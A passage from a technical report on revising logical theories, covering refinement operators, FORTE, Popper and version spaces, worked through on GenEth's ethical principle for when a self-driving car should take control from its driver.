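The second clause is more specific than the first, and both are reduced. To get from the first to the second, ρ0 would have to add the two new conditions one at a time. But "*y* has helped *z*" adds nothing by itself, since *x* has helped Ann and so somebody has helped somebody. ρ0 therefore excludes the intermediate clause because it is not reduced. Another of their counterexamples is a clause that ρ0 can't reach from any reduced clause, not even the most general one.

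They found another problem in how Shapiro measured size. He required every refinement to be larger than the original, and for his concrete operators he defined size as the number of symbols minus the number of distinct variables. "Of any two people, at least one likes the other" has size 4. It implies "everyone likes themselves" (when the two are the same person), which has size 2. The more specific statement is smaller, so it is not a refinement under Shapiro's definition.

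Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng's repaired operator, ρr, first rewrites a reduced clause in equivalent, redundant forms. It then makes two variables the same or inserts a more definite term, and removes whatever is redundant in the result. In the example about Ann, it can add "*y* has helped *z*" and "*u* has helped *v*," which are both redundant, and then identify *u* with *z*. The conditions now form a chain from *y* to *z* to *v* and are no longer redundant. Identifying *v* with *y* then produces the target. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng proved that ρr is strongly complete for reduced clauses. They define a refinement by its logical relation to the original clause and use size only to keep the search finite.

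Philip Laird's operator avoids this time-consuming detour by allowing redundant clauses throughout. It is also complete, but it adds many equivalent clauses to the search. In one small example, four of the seven refinements at the second step are equivalent to the starting clause. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng expected ρr's lower memory use to make up for its extra time on complex theories, but they hadn't tested this. Shapiro had also published code for a more permissive operator, similar to Laird's. The flaw was in ρ0 and a theorem about it, and the main loop works with any complete operator.

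### A complete operator for ethical principles

GenEth's language has none of these complications because its clauses are lists of lower bounds, with no variables that could stand for different individuals. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses the same form for a later agent, whose example principle consists of ten such lists.

Raising one lower bound by one is a complete refinement operator for this language. Let clauses *v* and *u* have bounds (*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ) and (*u*₁, …, *u*ₘ). If every *u*ᵢ is at least *v*ᵢ, any profile that satisfies *u* also satisfies *v*, so *u* is at least as specific. If some *u*ᵢ is lower than *v*ᵢ, the profile whose differentials are exactly *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ satisfies *u* but not *v*, so *u* is not at least as specific. Therefore *u* is more specific than *v* exactly when none of its bounds is lower and at least one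 is higher. Raising each bound *i* by one, *u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ times, turns *v* into any such *u*. This works from every starting clause, so the operator is strongly complete. Different lists of bounds also accept different sets of profiles, so no two distinct clauses are equivalent.

With the ranges that the six driving cases require, the language has 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 clauses, and none is more than 32 steps from the most general one. The operator generates some clauses more than once because it can raise the bounds in any order. For example, the clause "lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3" is three steps from the most general clause, and the operator can reach it by six different routes. Muggleton and De Raedt call an operator *optimal* if it generates each clause only once, and they criticize Shapiro's system for generating the same clauses repeatedly. In GenEth's language, an operator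 can easily avoid this repetition by working through the duties from first to last and never going back to an earlier one.

With this operator, Shapiro's loop can run on GenEth's cases. Suppose the loop tries the refinements with the fewest steps first and keeps only those that fit all the stored cases. On the first four driving cases, it does the following:

| New case | False clause | Theory after the repair |
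|---|---|---|
| 1 | the clause that accepts everything | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| 2 | autonomy ≥ −1 | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1), or lane ≥ 1 |
| 3 | none | unchanged |
| 4 | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3), or collision ≥ 1 |

On these cases, editing the old principle gives the same results that GenEth reached by starting over each time, and the edits record which clause each verdict refuted. The one arbitrary choice is in Case 4, the bale of hay, where "harm ≥ 1" takes as few steps as "collision ≥ 1" and fits equally well.

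### The diagnosis of Case 5

In Case 5, the driver is speeding for no apparent reason. Taking control has the profile (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), with the values in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. Leaving the driver alone has the same profile with the signs reversed, (0, 0, 2, −4, 0). The principle as it stood after Case 4 gets both wrong.

| Clause | Take control (should accept) | Leave alone (should reject) |
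|---|---|---|
| lane ≥ 1 | rejects, lane is 0 | rejects, lane is 0 |
| lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | rejects, autonomy is −2 | accepts |
| collision ≥ 1 | rejects, collision is 0 | rejects, collision is 0 |

The second clause is the false one. All its conditions hold for the mirror image, but its conclusion, that leaving the driver alone is preferable, contradicts the verdict. A program can find this clause without asking any questions, because a one-layer principle has no intermediate facts to ask about. Each condition compares a number in the profile with a bound, so the program can check every clause itself. If several clauses accept a negative case, all of them are false.

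Without the second clause, the principle accepts only the positive versions of Cases 2 and 4. Raising the clause's speed bound by one step, from −4 to −3, excludes the mirror image and recovers Cases 1 and 3. But no refinement of this clause can accept the preferred action in Case 5, because every refinement requires autonomy to be at least −1 and that action's autonomy is −2. The missing clause must come from a more general one. Shapiro's system can return to the clause that accepts everything, which it discarded in Case 1.

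A program that received the principle after Case 4 without this history, and could only make its clauses more specific, would get stuck. Kawasaki and colleagues ran into the same problem when adapting programs. A programmer often starts from a similar program, which may be too specific in one place and too general in another. To turn a program that adds a single element to the end of a list into one that joins two lists, for example, they first generalize it and then specialize the result. They therefore recommend refining in both directions.

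They also describe a procedure by Laird that treats the theory as a single unit instead of finding the false clause. If the theory accepts a negative case but still accepts every positive one, the procedure puts the theory's refinements in a queue. If the theory fails to accept a positive case, the procedure discards the theory without refining it. On Case 5 this would mean abandoning the entire principle, including the clauses about lane and collision, which had not caused the error.

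The diagnosis depends on the lower bound stored for speed in the second clause. Anderson and Anderson print this bound as −4, but before Case 5 the speed differentials only ran from −2 to 2, so a bound that imposes nothing should have been −2. If a program had stored −2 and kept it when the range widened, the clause would have rejected the mirror image, whose speed differential is −4. The principle would then have looked too weak but not too strong. GenEth avoids the problem by relearning everything, but a program that edits an old principle has to lower its unused bounds whenever a range grows.

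### Principles with layers

Backtracing would become useful again if ethical principles defined some of their own terms. Suppose that, under one principle, the car should take control if this prevents serious harm, and any physical injury counts as serious harm. If the car takes control from a driver to prevent a bruise and the ethicist objects, the objection alone doesn't show whether the rule or the definition is wrong. The system would have to query the ethicist about whether a bruise is serious harm.

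The answer matters because other rules may use the same term, and correcting its definition would change them all. Correcting the rule about taking control would change only that rule.

But the ethicist now has to judge an abstraction, whereas Anderson and Anderson rely on ethicists agreeing about which features matter in a particular case and which action is right. Two ethicists might agree that the car should leave the driver alone but disagree about whether the bruise is serious. One might think it isn't, while the other thinks it is but that the driver's autonomy outweighs it. The same verdict would then lead to different repairs. And if "serious" only means "bad enough to justify taking control," asking whether the bruise is serious is the same as asking whether the car should take control, so the definition adds nothing.

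Leaving the question out has its own cost, as an experiment by Wogulis shows. His system A3 revises layered theories without an oracle. It provisionally assumes that some intermediate fact is true or false and checks whether the assumption would correct the example. He gave A3 a faulty theory about which students must repay their loans. A condition was missing from the definition of continuous enrollment, namely that the student had never left school. A3 typically put the condition into the definition of a part-time student instead. The revised theory classified students just as well, but no expert would accept that definition. Wogulis found that examples of the intermediate concept, such as particular part-time students, could prevent this kind of mistake. (He also tried A3 on damaged versions of a layered theory of moral reasoning, so the idea of repairing such theories is older than GenEth.)

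In practice, GenEth's principles also depend on a hidden layer of judgments, such as the judgment that taking control scores 2 on preventing harm. The ethicist supplies these scores in the published cases, but a working robot would have to estimate them. Anderson and Anderson assign factors such as time and probability to the components that make these estimates, not to the principle. A robot may therefore do the wrong thing because an estimate is wrong, even if its principle is sound. Backtracing at this level would raise mostly factual questions, such as whether the vehicle behind was really about to hit the car, and an engineer could answer many of them without an ethicist.

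### Learning from failures

Current inductive logic programming has kept Shapiro's emphasis on refutation but mostly dropped the oracle. Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced the best-known example, a system named Popper, in *Learning Programs by Learning from Failures* (2021). Popper uses a constraint solver to generate a complete candidate theory, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into a constraint on later candidates. It rules out everything more general than a theory that is too strong and everything more specific than one that is too weak. Because Popper tries small theories first, the first one that succeeds is also one of the smallest that can.

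The principle after Case 4 is both too strong and too weak on Case 5. Popper's constraints would therefore exclude every repair that only adds clauses or lowers bounds, and every repair that only removes clauses or raises bounds. Any remaining repair must combine both kinds of change. This conclusion can be reached without asking a question or deciding which clause is at fault.

Later work returned to finding which part of a failed theory is responsible. In *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Their Failures* (2023), Morel and Cropper analyze the theory's attempted proofs to find that part, sometimes down to a single condition. This gives stronger constraints. For example, the second clause of the driving principle accepts the mirror image of Case 5 by itself, so no correct principle can contain that clause or a more general one. In 2024 Cropper and Céline Hocquette extended the idea to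 the smallest fragments that no solution can contain, which cut learning times by as much as 99 percent on some problems.

These systems still build their theories from scratch, using the failures as a guide. AutoSpec, the 2026 system for AI agents' safety rules, is closer to Shapiro's debugger in that it revises existing rules.

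## How FORTE repairs a whole theory

Shapiro's system finds a false clause by questioning an oracle, someone who knows the answers, but FORTE (First-Order Revision of Theories from Examples) doesn't need one. It takes an incorrect theory and a set of positive and negative examples, considers all the examples at once, and looks for a "minimally revised" theory that gets them all right. Richards and Mooney (1995), in *Automated Refinement of First-Order Horn-Clause Domain Theories*, assume that the examples are consistent, meaning that at least one correct theory exists.

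The word "minimally" rules out the easy solution of deleting every clause and adding a new one for each positive example. The result would fit the examples but probably nothing else. Since Richards and Mooney assume that the original theory is roughly right, they want the new one to resemble it in wording and consequences. FORTE therefore makes small edits and tries to make few of them, but it can't guarantee that its repair is the smallest possible.

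FORTE's predecessor, EITHER, revised theories whose clauses contain no variables. Mooney reports in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* that, with 100 training examples, EITHER raised the accuracy of experts' rules for diagnosing soybean diseases by 30 percentage points. GenEth's principles also contain no variables, so EITHER would have been powerful enough to revise them.

### Finding where to edit

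FORTE first tries to derive every example from the theory. If it can derive a negative example, it marks every clause used in the derivation, since making any of these clauses more specific might block the derivation.

A wrongly rejected positive example is harder to trace. Suppose a theory defines "sister" in two steps. A is B's sister if A is the daughter of some C and C is a parent of B. A is C's daughter if A is female and C is A's parent. If the derivation fails at "C is a parent of B," FORTE marks that condition. It also marks "A is the daughter of C" and, within the definition of "daughter," "C is A's parent," because these conditions determined who C was. It does not mark "A is female," because that condition held and did not affect the choice of C.

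Each marked place is a *revision point*. Its *potential* is the number of different examples that marked it, which is the most that an edit there could correct. A clause that helped the theory accept five negative examples has a potential of five. The whole procedure is this loop:

```
repeat:
    test the theory on all examples and mark the revision points
    sort the points by potential, highest first
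    for each point, until its potential is below the best score so far:
        propose edits with every suitable operator
        score each edit by its net gain in correct answers
    make the best edit if it improves the theory
until no edit improves the theory
```

If two edits score equally well, FORTE chooses the one that leaves the smaller theory. The potentials save work because, once FORTE has found an edit that corrects four examples, it can ignore every point with a potential of three or less.

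The loop always ends, because each round increases the number of correct answers. But it can end too early at a *local maximum*, where the theory still makes mistakes but no available edit improves it. Richards and Mooney reduce this risk by scoring edits on the whole training set and using several kinds of edit.

Shapiro's questions establish that a particular clause is false. FORTE identifies only clauses that might be wrong, and chooses among them by trying out repairs. If edits in two different places would correct the same examples, those examples don't determine which edit is right.

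### The six operators

Adding and deleting clauses and conditions is enough to turn any theory into any other. FORTE's six operators combine these four basic changes into larger steps. The operators are easiest to follow in examples about family relationships, which Richards and Mooney used for their main tests.

**Delete rule** removes a clause. If a theory includes a clause that makes every married man an uncle, removing it may be the best repair.

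**Add antecedent** makes a clause more specific by adding conditions. For example, a clause that defines a father as any parent also accepts mothers, and adding the condition "is male" corrects it. If the added conditions also exclude some positive examples, FORTE keeps the narrowed clause and narrows the original again in a different way to cover those examples, so one clause can become several.

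Adding conditions one at a time, as FOIL does, fails when only a combination of conditions helps. In one example, Christopher is Colin's grandfather but not Arthur's. No single condition separates the two cases, because Colin and Arthur both have parents and neither is married or has children. The definition needs two parent links at once. For such cases FORTE uses *relational pathfinding*, which treats the family as a network and searches outward from both people until the searches meet. To learn "uncle" from Arthur and his niece Charlotte, it goes from Arthur to his parents and from Charlotte to hers. Another step from Arthur's side reaches Victoria, who is his sister and Charlotte's mother. The path becomes the core of the clause, and FORTE then uses the one-at-a-time method to add the condition that an uncle is male.

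**Delete antecedent** makes a clause more general. If a theory requires mothers to be married, FORTE can drop that condition as long as this doesn't make the theory cover any new negative examples. It tries dropping conditions one at a time, then in combinations.

**Add rule** keeps the original clause and revises a copy. FORTE removes the conditions in the copy that exclude the missing positive examples, along with any that aren't needed to exclude negative ones, and then narrows the copy again. For example, a theory that recognizes only parents' brothers as uncles could gain a second clause for uncles by marriage.

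**Identification** uses a similarity between clauses to form a new one. Suppose a theory has two clauses for uncles. One defines an uncle as a male "aunt-or-uncle," and the other defines him as a male sibling of a parent. The theory's only clause for "aunt-or-uncle" covers relatives by marriage, so it misses an aunt who is a parent's sister. Because the two uncle clauses differ in only one part, FORTE conjectures that any sibling of a parent is an "aunt-or-uncle." It replaces the second uncle clause with this more general clause, which also covers the aunt.

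**Absorption** works in the other direction. Suppose a theory defines an uncle as a male sibling of a parent, which leaves out uncles by marriage. The theory also has the term "aunt-or-uncle", which covers relatives by blood and by marriage. FORTE finds that the uncle clause contains one of the definitions of "aunt-or-uncle" and replaces that definition with the broader term.

Identification and absorption depend on intermediate terms, which GenEth's one-layer principles lack. In a layered ethical principle, both operators could make sweeping changes. If a rule about preventing injury failed to cover one case of financial ruin, and the theory counted injury and financial ruin as "serious harm," absorption could rewrite the rule to cover every kind of serious harm. The ethicist may not have intended such a broad rule, but FORTE would reject the change only if a training case contradicted it.

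### Damaged families and student programs

For their main experiments, Richards and Mooney invented a family of 86 people across five generations. They used 744 positive and 1,488 negative examples of 12 relationships, such as wife and nephew. A correct theory needed 15 clauses. They damaged copies of it at random by adding, deleting and changing clauses, conditions and variables, had FORTE repair them, and tested each repaired theory on examples that FORTE had not seen.

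Five damaged theories had an average of 3.6 errors and an initial accuracy of 91.65 percent. Two thirds of the examples are negative, so a theory that accepts nothing would score about 67 percent. FORTE revised these theories and, for comparison, learned new ones from scratch. The revised theories were more accurate than the new ones at every training set size.

A second experiment used theories with two to eight errors. With 50 training examples, revision always did better than learning from scratch. With 100, it did better on theories with up to six errors but worse on those with eight, where as many as half of the clauses might be faulty. In more than 1,300 runs, FORTE got stuck at a local maximum only nine times, and even then its theories were more than 98 percent accurate on the training examples.

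These results favor revision when examples are scarce, and ethical verdicts that people agree on are scarce. But Richards and Mooney knew a correct theory existed, because they had started with one and damaged it. Nobody can count the errors in an ethical principle in advance to decide whether it is worth keeping.

They also collected 23 faulty programs from undergraduates, who handed in their first attempts before running them. The programs were supposed to find a path through a network, insert an element into a list or sort a list. FORTE repaired all 23, which is not very surprising because it could also write these programs from scratch. The amount of the students' work it kept is more impressive. One student had tried to find paths by stepping inward from both ends at once, and had written a clause that followed a link backward. FORTE kept the unusual approach and turned the bad clause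 into one for paths of two steps, which the approach needs to find paths of even length.

FORTE worked without an oracle, and examples of the final verdict don't determine what the intermediate terms mean, so it could fix a program and still get part of it wrong. For example, it repaired a program for reversing lists by completing a helper procedure that joins two lists. The reversing program then worked, but the helper was correct only if the second list had exactly one element, because the program never called it with anything else. Wogulis's A3 made the same sort of mistake with its definition of a part-time student.

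Richards and Mooney also used FORTE to diagnose a fault. They gave it a correct model of part of the space shuttle's fuel system and a simulated record of that system with a leak. FORTE deleted the constraint that all fuel leaving the tank must enter the next section of pipe, and this deletion served as the diagnosis. A similar method might help with ethical disagreement. Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth can show whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, to what degree they are present or how much weight they carry. Revising one ethicist's principle to fit another's verdicts would show which clauses they disagree about.

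### Repairing the driving principle

GenEth's driving cases are small enough to work through with FORTE's operators. The repair below is a hand calculation made for this text, not a run of FORTE. It starts with the principle that GenEth had learned from the first four cases:

> lane ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3), or collision ≥ 1.

The six cases together give 12 profiles, and this principle gets eight of them right. The four mistakes come from Case 5, the driver who is speeding for no reason, and Case 6, the driver who isn't braking for a person ahead. In both, the principle rejects taking control and accepts leaving the driver alone.

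Both wrong acceptances come from the second clause, so it has a potential of 2 as a place to specialize. The two wrong rejections mark all three clauses, because in a one-layer theory a rejected profile satisfies none of the clauses. The potentials therefore don't help much in choosing where to generalize.

Deleting the second clause would correct two profiles but lose the preferred actions in Cases 1 and 3, for no net gain. Adding conditions to the clause works better. "Speed ≥ −3" excludes the wrong action in Case 5, and raising the bound on harm from −3 to −1 excludes the wrong action in Case 6. The clause still accepts the right actions in Cases 1 and 3, so the principle is now correct on 10 profiles.

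The preferred actions in Cases 5 and 6 are still missing. Deleting a condition from an existing clause won't help. Without its only condition, the lane clause or the collision clause would accept everything, and without its condition on autonomy, the long clause would accept the wrong action in Case 1. The remaining option is to add rules. A copy of the lane clause, stripped of its condition and narrowed again, becomes "speed ≥ 3" for Case 5 and "harm ≥ 1" for Case 6. The speed bound has to be at least 3 because the wrong action in Case 3, stopping the driver on the way to the hospital, has a speed differential of 2. The repaired principle is

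> lane ≥ 1, or collision ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −3 and harm ≥ −1), or speed ≥ 3, or harm ≥ 1.

The table shows its results on all 12 profiles, with the differentials in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. In the six negative profiles, lane, collision and harm are never above 0 and speed is never above 2, so only the long clause could accept any of them.

| Case | Positive profile | Accepted by | Negative profile | Fails the long clause on |
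|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | long clause | (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) | autonomy |
| 2 | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | lane ≥ 1 | (0, −2, 2, 0, 0) | lane |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | long clause, harm ≥ 1 | (0, 0, −2, 2, −2) | autonomy, harm |
| 4 | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | collision ≥ 1, harm ≥ 1 | (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4) | harm |
| 5 | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | speed ≥ 3 | (0, 0, 2, −4, 0) | speed |
| 6 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | harm ≥ 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0, −2) | harm |

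(The calculation prefers conditions that keep every positive case. FOIL's own measure would first add "harm ≥ 1" to the old second clause, lose Case 1, and need another clause to recover it.)

The collision clause is redundant here, as it was in the principle that GenEth relearned from all six cases. FORTE would keep it anyway, because deleting it doesn't correct anything.

The repaired and relearned principles share three of their five clauses and differ only in how they treat speed. Of the 3,645 profiles in which taking control lowers autonomy by 2, the repaired principle selects only one of the two actions in 930, and the relearned principle does so in 1,070. They select opposite actions in exactly one profile, (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which represents a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. The relearned principle selects taking control, and the repaired one selects leaving the driver alone.

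The original four-case principle also did not call for intervention with this driver, and none of the six verdicts concerns mild speeding. GenEth changed its answer because it started over, while the repair removed only what Case 5 contradicted. Keeping the old answer may have been a mistake, though. In the Ethical Turing Test, the project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on mild speeding, which counts against the repaired principle if this profile describes the case correctly.

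The repair also made a correct answer wrong. Suppose a driver is *greatly* exceeding the limit to get a passenger to a hospital, which gives taking control the profile (0, 0, −2, 4, −2). Under both the four-case principle and the relearned one, the driver should be left alone. The repaired principle accepts both actions, because its new speed clause has no exception for saving a life. Editing an old principle protects its answers only on the training cases.

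### Shielding a duty from revision

An ethicist might want to prevent such damage. FORTE has an optional module for this, the *fundamental domain theory*, whose definitions no operator may change. Richards and Mooney give two reasons for using it. Shielding the part of a theory that is known to be correct leaves fewer places to search, and shielded definitions can use features of the programming language that FORTE can't revise.

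The simplest way to shield a duty is to shield a clause such as "harm ≥ 1," so that the principle always accepts an action that protects people better than the alternative. This protects the duty only partly, because other clauses can still accept the opposite action, as the lane clause does when the driver has swerved to avoid a person. And if an ethicist judged that some small reduction in harm did not justify taking control, no repair would be possible, because changing the other clauses can't stop a shielded clause from accepting an action.

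Every clause needs a condition such as "harm ≥ −1" to stop other duties from outweighing harm. FORTE's second optional module, the *revision verifier*, could enforce this by checking proposed edits against rules of the domain. In models of physical systems, for example, it rejects equations that add quantities with different units. An ethicist could put the harm condition into every clause of the driving principle and have the verifier reject any edit that removed it. The repaired principle would still fit all 12 profiles. A car following it would also leave the driver alone on the fast trip to the hospital and when the driver swerves around a person.

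But none of the six verdicts requires that condition, so the ethicist would be adding a moral commitment that no later verdict could overturn. Ross's theory offers no reason to shield a threshold, because he gave none. He might have approved of shielding in general, since he thought the duties self-evident and verdicts on particular acts only probable. But he thought it self-evident that each duty counts in an act's favor, and GenEth's language already guarantees this. Its conditions are all lower bounds, so satisfying a duty better can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

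### Revisers after FORTE

*Revising Relational Domain Theories* (Wogulis, 1991) introduced AUDREY, a close contemporary of FORTE that also adds, removes and generalizes clauses. Mooney's group later built RAPTURE, which attaches degrees of certainty to rules. It adjusts these numbers first and adds rules only if that isn't enough. A similar order might suit ethics, where weights alone reproduce the driving verdicts but not the medical ones. Another successor, NEITHER, can learn clauses that require only a certain number of their conditions to hold, such as any two out of three.

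INTHELEX takes examples one at a time, like Shapiro's system, but needs no oracle. Esposito, Semeraro and colleagues (2000), in *Multistrategy Theory Revision*, tested it on the positive examples from FORTE's family. Starting with no theory of the 12 relationships and training on 40 percent of these examples, it reached an average accuracy of 94.27 percent on the rest, though it was given definitions of "sibling" and "aunt-or-uncle", which made the task easier. When no edit can accommodate an example, INTHELEX stores it as an exception. In an ethical principle, such an exception would preserve the ethicist's verdict on that case but would not change how the principle applies to similar cases.

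AutoSpec, a 2026 system that revises safety rules for AI agents, is the current system most similar to FORTE. It can add or drop conditions, add exceptions and add new rules, and it makes an edit only if the overall score improves. A logic learner named ILASP suggests which conditions to use by comparing the dangerous actions that the rules missed with the safe ones that they blocked. Ma and colleagues guarantee only that no single edit could improve the final rules, so AutoSpec, like FORTE, can stop at a local maximum.

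They measured success by F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect rules. For agents that run code, revision raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 and cut false alarms from 31 to 2. Without ILASP's suggestions, the revised rules scored 0.48, worse than the experts' originals, because they fitted the training cases too closely. For household robots, revision raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.93. The household robot result is weaker evidence because its error counts cover all 52 unsafe recordings in the data, apparently including those used for the revision.

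### Language models that propose the rules

In FORTE, fixed operators generate the candidate repairs. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 generate them with a language model instead and check them with logic. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, start with a theory of 56 to 72 rules for answering questions about images. They delete some rules and ask a language model to extend the remaining theory to fit new examples. A solver reports errors in the proposed rules, the model corrects them, and the system checks that the theory still answers earlier examples correctly. A few examples were usually enough. But the method only adds rules and doesn't look for false ones already in the theory, so it would not have found the faulty clause in the driving principle.

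*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) divides the work differently, with a language model proposing a logical formula and a symbolic program repairing it. If the formula accepts too much, the program adds a restriction, and if it accepts too little, the program adds an alternative. The model then receives the best version so far and its remaining errors. In all nine comparisons, this method solved more problems than asking the model repeatedly, by 6 to 25 percentage points. The repairs reduced errors in more than 80 percent of the faulty proposals but immediately corrected fewer than 8 percent, and most solutions took several rounds.

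Fitting every example did not guarantee that the rule was right. On 64 difficult problems, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a formula that fit all the training examples 89 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of its answers were also right on all the new examples. This matters for GenEth because its principles also fit all their training cases.

Other systems use logic to check facts or reasoning. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a model that handles images and text supplies both facts and possible rule structures. If the logic learner can't find a rule that fits, the system queries the model again about each fact, one at a time, before changing the set of possible rules. An ethical learner could recheck duty scores in the same way, since an apparent exception to a principle may only be a badly scored case. In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), the learner Popper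 produces a table of rules for combining relations, and a program uses the table to check a language model's reasoning step by step.

*DeFAb* (2026) is a set of test problems in which the answer is an edit to an explicit theory. The grader recomputes everything the edited theory predicts, including consequences that whoever proposed the edit did not mention. The same kind of check on the repaired driving principle exposed the problem with the fast trip to the hospital.

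A language model can use the meanings of the names in a theory, which FORTE could not. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In its system, a model proposes clauses, a logic program tests them and reports whether they are too general or too specific, and the model tries again. The system solved all 30 standard problems with each of three models, in an average of 1.4 to 1.7 rounds. The program Popper also solved all 30 and averaged 6.8 rounds, but its rounds were much shorter. When codes such as *p*₁ replaced every meaningful name, the models still solved all 30 problems but needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds.

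When a model proposes ethical principles, the names of the duties could bias it as well as help it. A model given the names "harm" and "autonomy" may propose thresholds based on its prior assumptions about those duties, and many such proposals would fit the verdicts because there are only six. Hiding the names would show how much of a proposed principle comes from the ethicists' verdicts and how much from the model's assumptions.

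## Version spaces keep every principle the verdicts allow

GenEth, Shapiro's system and FORTE each produce a single theory, although many others would fit the same cases. The relearned and the repaired driving principles both fit all six verdicts but give different answers about a driver who is mildly speeding. Tom Mitchell's method keeps every theory in the language that fits all the cases so far, a set called the version space, and treats a question as answered only if all those theories give the same answer.

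Listing the members of a version space is rarely practical. The toy language with two duties, fidelity (*f*) and the relief of distress (*r*), has 48,620 theories. The accident verdict leaves 38,830 of them, and the suitcase verdict leaves 15,680. Mitchell's solution was to store only the most specific members, *S*, and the most general members, *G*. As the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* states, the version space consists of the theories that lie between a member of *S* and a member of *G*.

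In the toy language, each boundary has a single member. After the two verdicts they are

> *S*: (*f* ≥ −2 and *r* ≥ 4), or (*f* ≥ 2 and *r* ≥ −1)
>
> *G*: *r* ≥ 2, or *f* ≥ 3, or (*f* ≥ −1 and *r* ≥ −3).

*S* accepts 22 of the 81 profiles, so all 15,680 theories accept those 22. *G* rejects another 22, so all the theories reject them too. These 44 profiles are *settled*. The other 37 are open, and they include (−2, 3), the medium-sized need for which two equally good theories gave different answers.

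### Candidate elimination

Mitchell's algorithm for updating the boundaries is called *candidate elimination*. It begins with the widest possible gap between them and narrows the gap with each case:

```
S ← {the theory that accepts nothing}
G ← {the theory that accepts everything}
for each judged case x:
    if x is positive:
        remove from G every theory that rejects x
        replace each theory in S that rejects x with its most specific
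            generalizations that accept x and are no more general
            than some member of G
        keep only the most specific theories in S
    if x is negative:
        remove from S every theory that accepts x
        replace each theory in G that accepts x with its most general
            specializations that reject x and are no more specific
            than some member of S
        keep only the most general theories in G
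```

In the accident case, *S* starts by accepting nothing, and the positive profile (−2, 4) gives it the clause "*f* ≥ −2 and *r* ≥ 4," which accepts that profile and any other at least as good on both duties. *G* starts by accepting everything, and the negative profile (2, −4) narrows it to "*f* ≥ 3, or *r* ≥ −3." The suitcase case then adds a second clause to *S* and excludes a second set of profiles from *G*.

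Candidate elimination never backtracks. *S* only becomes more general and *G* only more specific, so a theory that drops out never returns. When Shapiro's loop reached Case 5, it had to go back to a clause it had discarded at Case 1. Shapiro's system also has to store every fact, whereas candidate elimination can discard a case after updating the boundaries, because they contain everything the case implied.

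The order of the cases makes no difference either. Each verdict rules out a fixed set of theories, and the version space is whatever remains after all the exclusions. GenEth's growing vocabulary doesn't change this, as long as the program gives the older cases a score of zero on each duty they didn't include.

If the language contains the correct theory and the verdicts are right, the version space contains the correct theory too. Every member gives the same answer for a settled profile, so that answer must be correct, even when nobody knows which member is correct. A single learned theory comes with no such guarantee. If *S* and *G* meet, only one theory is left, which shows that learning is complete. However, one mistaken verdict can permanently eliminate the correct theory.

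### How large the boundaries can get

In some languages, even the boundaries become too large to store. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, cites his result from the previous year that in languages where a theory is a single clause, *S* never has more than one member, but *G* can grow exponentially with the number of cases.

Suppose there are 20 duties and the positive case does well on all of them. Each of ten negative cases falls short on a separate pair of duties and does as well as the positive case on the rest. To exclude a negative case, the clause needs a condition on either duty in that case's pair. A most general clause has exactly one condition for each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 most general clauses. With 40 duties and 20 negative cases, there would be more than a million.

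The problem gets worse when each example contains more than one object. Haussler considered scenes with exactly two objects, described only by yes-or-no attributes, with no relations between them. Both boundaries can then grow exponentially, and even deciding whether any concept in the language fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) offers a simple remedy for single clauses, which is to keep *S* but replace *G* with a list of the negative cases. The list contains the same information, because a theory at least as general as *S* belongs to the version space exactly when it rejects every case on the list. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) and *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) connect version spaces to the question of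 whether any theory fits a given set of cases. A program that can answer this question doesn't need boundaries. It can test whether a profile is settled by adding it to the cases, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checking each time whether any theory still fits. The profile is settled if only one label is possible.

### The boundaries of the driving principle

GenEth's language allows any number of clauses, which makes its version spaces simpler. A set of profiles is *upward-closed* if, for every profile in it, it also contains every profile at least as high on all the duties. A clause made of lower bounds accepts an upward-closed set, and so does a list of such clauses joined by "or." Conversely, any upward-closed set can be expressed with one clause for each profile in it, using that profile's differentials as the lower bounds. Each clause accepts its profile and any higher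 ones, all of which are in the set, so together the clauses accept exactly that set. GenEth's language can therefore express every upward-closed set and no others.

A principle that accepts a positive case must also accept every profile at least as good as that case on every duty. *S* is the single principle that accepts only those profiles, with one clause per positive case. Likewise, a principle that rejects a negative case must reject every profile at most as good as that case on every duty. *G* is the single principle that rejects those profiles and accepts all others.

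To check a new profile, a program only has to compare it with the stored cases. Writing out *G* could still take exponentially many clauses, so it is better to store *G* as a list of negative cases, as Hirsh did.

In the six driving cases, differentials range from −4 to 4 for collision, speed and harm and from −2 to 2 for lane and autonomy, which allows 18,225 profiles. The counts below were calculated for this report from the published cases.

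*S* accepts 1,645 profiles. They form five overlapping boxes instead of six, because Case 4 (the bale of hay) is at least as good as Case 6 (the person ahead) on every duty, and so its box lies inside the other. *G* rejects the mirror images of those 1,645 profiles and accepts the remaining 16,580. Written as clauses, *G* is

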